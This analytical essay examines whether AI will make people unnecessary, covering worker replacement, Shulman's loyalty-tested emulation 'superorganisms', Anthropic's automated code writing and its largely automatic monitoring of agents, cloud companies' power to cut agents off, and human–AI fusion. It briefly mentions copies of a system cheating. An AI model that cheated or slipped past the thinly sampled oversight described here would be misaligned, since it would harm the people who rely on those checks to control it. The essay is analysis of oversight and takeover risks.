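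*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises a different part of the argument, the assumption that AI will progress without interruption while people gradually lose influence. This assumption is open to doubt because unemployed voters might elect a government that restricts AI, and companies might stop buying chips if their customers had no money. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that such reactions work only if they come while people still have influence.

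### Oil, apes and software

Most of this argument requires only that something can replace people, whatever it is made of. Oil revenue replaces citizens' taxes, though oil has no intelligence. Kings who distrusted their subjects hired foreign soldiers, who were also human. If a laboratory bred apes that could do any job in return for food, employers would have the same reason to replace their staff with apes as with machines.

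One step does depend on digital hardware. Kulveit and colleagues expect the switch to machines to be fast partly because AI systems are so easy to copy. By a rough calculation, if the laboratory started with a million apes and their number doubled every 20 years, they would take about 235 years to match the world's workforce of about 3.6 billion. A million digital workers whose number doubled every year would take about twelve years, with growth limited by the supply of chips and electricity.

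| Step in the argument | What it requires | Does it depend on digital hardware? |
|---|---|---|
| States and companies serve people partly because they need them | People who can refuse to cooperate | No |
| Something else does the work better or more cheaply | Any replacement, such as oil, apes or software | No |
| Replacement reaches most jobs within a few decades | Workers that multiply quickly | Yes, in practice |
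| Rulers no longer fear a mutiny | Replacements that obey | Partly, because copies are easier to test |
| Institutions stop serving people | No other protection, such as law or custom | No |

The digital step shortens the change from ten generations to less than a working life. Voters and courts might adapt to the slower change without much trouble. Hanson's argument about copyable workers also relies on their being digital.

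### An army from one saved file

Organisations are powerful, but they waste a lot of their power because their members have interests of their own. Suppose a president's order passes through six levels of officials, and each level carries out 90% of what it receives, because some officials are lazy and others take bribes. Only about 53% of the order reaches the bottom. If each level carried out 99%, about 94% would reach the bottom.

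Carl Shulman argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that copied minds could largely avoid this. An employer could save one emulation of a human brain, test the loyalty of thousands of its copies in staged situations, and then staff a whole office with copies of the version that passed. Because experience might gradually change a copy's values, each copy would agree to work for a short time before a fresh copy of the same saved file replaced it.

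Shulman calls a group whose members will sacrifice themselves in this way a superorganism. It could solve problems that normally require courts. For example, a company that breeds a better worker has to stop customers from copying the worker, or its price will collapse. Copies that shared the company's aims would decline to reproduce. Shulman expects such groups to outcompete emulations that care about their own survival, because an economy with very low wages would reward even a small advantage.

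The same ability could fill an army, a police force and a civil service with officials who all hold the same opinions. Shulman notes that they could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent dictatorship. The ability might also make war more attractive. A surprise attack might destroy a rival country but provoke retaliation that killed 90% of the attacker's own population. This would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but a superorganism could rebuild its numbers from saved files once it had captured enough hardware. But two such countries could also exchange inspectors and reset them after every visit, so neither would learn the other's secrets.

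This argument depends much more on digital storage than the argument about replacing people does. An army of human clones would share genes but not opinions, and nobody could return a disillusioned soldier to an earlier state of mind.

Shulman calls the paper a very brief sketch, and it leaves at least one large difficulty unsolved. Copies that start with identical motives may not behave alike for long, as Vaid's experiments on cheating showed. Frequent resets would help with this, but not with a fault in the saved file, which every official would share. In human organisations the person who reports a crime is often someone with different loyalties from everybody else, and a civil service of copies would have nobody like that.

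It is also unclear whether many people would accept such a life. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys her body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that she dies. But even if only one person in a thousand accepted such a life, an employer could copy that person as often as it liked.

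### How many people does Anthropic need?

Today's language models already resemble Shulman's workers in one respect, since each new session starts from the same saved weights. The companies that make them are probably the best place to look for people becoming unnecessary. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By September the share was over 90%, according to the company's share prospectus, as described in Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). Infobae adds that the prospectus doesn't define a "contribution" or explain how much of the code is used without human changes.

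Meanwhile, Anthropic's staff grew from 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that since April the company's own use of Claude, valued at customer prices, has exceeded its monthly spending on staff, excluding pay in shares. Claude took over most of one kind of work while the company hired more than four thousand people.

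This is only weak evidence that people will remain necessary. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, machines gradually take over every task. Wages rise at first, because people become more valuable in the remaining tasks, then collapse shortly before machines take over the last ones. We would therefore expect busy hiring early on, whether or not people eventually become unnecessary.

The work left for people is mostly choosing problems and judging results. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem about whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had earlier closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 in computing. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

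In another test, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had followed a wrong lead and asked several models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the best model's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. Claude would therefore be a poor replacement for a researcher who is choosing well, though it can often help one who has followed a wrong lead.

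Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude does none of this work without human involvement. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November test of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch's own office. None met Epoch's standard for employees.

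Supervision is also becoming partly automatic. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. A program checks each action before it happens, and that month it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work a week for further automatic checks, and people look at about 50 of them. People still make the final judgement, but only on a tiny sample that programs select. That fits Kulveit and colleagues' prediction that AI would soon work too fast for people to oversee closely.

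### Who can turn the computers off?

The agents own none of the equipment they run on, and for a long time their makers didn't either. *The small club of AI giants* (Hindustan Times, 2026), which summarises a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, reported in February that OpenAI and Anthropic didn't control chips, data centres or cloud platforms, and depended on long-term deals with companies that did. This is changing. Klein (2026) writes in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* that the AI companies are becoming "hyperscalers", operators of enormous data centres.

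Few organisations can afford to build AI infrastructure on the scale of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The four companies spent more than $1.1 trillion on it between 2023 and June 2026, according to The Insider's *Google, Amazon, Microsoft и Meta с 2023 года вложили в ИИ-инфраструктуру*, and planned to spend about $745 billion in 2026 alone. If a cloud company's board of directors decided to cut off a customer, thousands of that customer's AI agents could stop the same afternoon, however clever they were.

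Cloud companies' control over the largest AI models is the best evidence for the view that structure matters more than material, because it comes from property law and contracts. But it also depends on the companies owning physical hardware that almost nobody else can supply. If any home computer could run these models, a contract with a cloud company would give the company very little control over them.

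### Drug trials and elections

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society but think that people and organisations will set the pace. Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but a drug still has to go through clinical trials, which take years because of regulations and safety risks. Amdahl's law applies here too. If a drug takes four years to discover and six to test, even instant discovery would only cut the total from ten years to six.

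They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results anyone can check and open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote. This difference explains how agents could settle the Navier–Stokes question, where a computer can verify the proof, and still fail to write an acceptable paper.

Anthropic, which has reason to advertise the speed of its products, partly agrees. It found that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and it concedes that more intelligence "can't hold elections sooner than a constitution dictates". Fast signals and exact copies therefore bring less influence than they might seem to, as long as the process includes people, who work more slowly.

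It is less certain that they will stay there. Kapoor and colleagues don't want to preserve the delays for their own sake. They ask, for instance, whether computer simulations could make drug testing faster, and a faster test might well need fewer volunteers and doctors. A new company can also avoid having to reorganise staff by not hiring them in the first place. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that is gradual by definition, so slow adoption doesn't refute them. The two groups disagree about what institutions will do with the extra time. Kapoor and colleagues think reform can keep institutions useful to the public, while Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody yet has a plausible plan for stopping the process.

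### Mitochondria

The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggest that people and machines might merge rather than compete for the same jobs. They argue that humans and AI could one day function as a single "evolutionary individual", meaning a unit that natural selection favours or eliminates as a whole, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*.

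Rainey and Hochberg's model is an event around two billion years ago, when one microbe came to live inside another. The inner microbe's descendants, the mitochondria, now supply most of the energy in our cells. Neither organism can live alone, and they reproduce together. Human mitochondria have kept only 37 genes, whereas free-living bacteria usually have thousands. Rainey and Hochberg see early signs of a similar dependence on AI, and heise online's *Research* gives the example of AI's influence on how people choose their partners.

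Dependence alone doesn't make a tool part of an individual, however. The institute's later release, *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, in effect requires human–AI systems to meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection as combined units. Families don't currently meet these conditions, because a child doesn't inherit her mother's chatbot the way she inherits her mother's mitochondria, and she can change chatbots whenever she likes.

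A company comes closer. Suppose a chain of clinics opens a new branch with the same staff rules, AI agents and stored instructions as its most profitable one, and closes branches that lose money. The branches vary, pass on their organisation, and succeed depending on how well people and software work together. But staff can resign and the software can serve a competitor, so the parts don't survive or fail together as a cell and its mitochondria do.

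In 2026 Rainey added another route, the autogenic transition, in which a lineage produces the new component itself instead of absorbing an outsider. AI would fit this description better than it would fit the mitochondria example, since people made it. Rainey also uses transmissible cancers as an example. A facial cancer of Tasmanian devils spreads when the animals bite one another, and its cells descend from those of a single devil that died decades ago. They now reproduce as a separate lineage at the expense of other devils, so something that a lineage produces can also escape from it.

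Fusion wouldn't guarantee people much power either. Mitochondria are indispensable, and there are vast numbers of them, but the genes in the cell's nucleus largely control when they multiply. People could likewise be necessary to the whole but have little say in what it does. The outcome will depend less on technology than on how societies, governments and institutions shape the relationship, according to the account of Rainey and Hochberg's paper that idw, a German science news service, distributed.

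Anthropic is already a looser kind of combination, made up of about 5,300 people and tens of thousands of agents. Its market power depends on both groups, because the people could not write as much code without the agents, and the agents have not yet shown that they could decide what to build.
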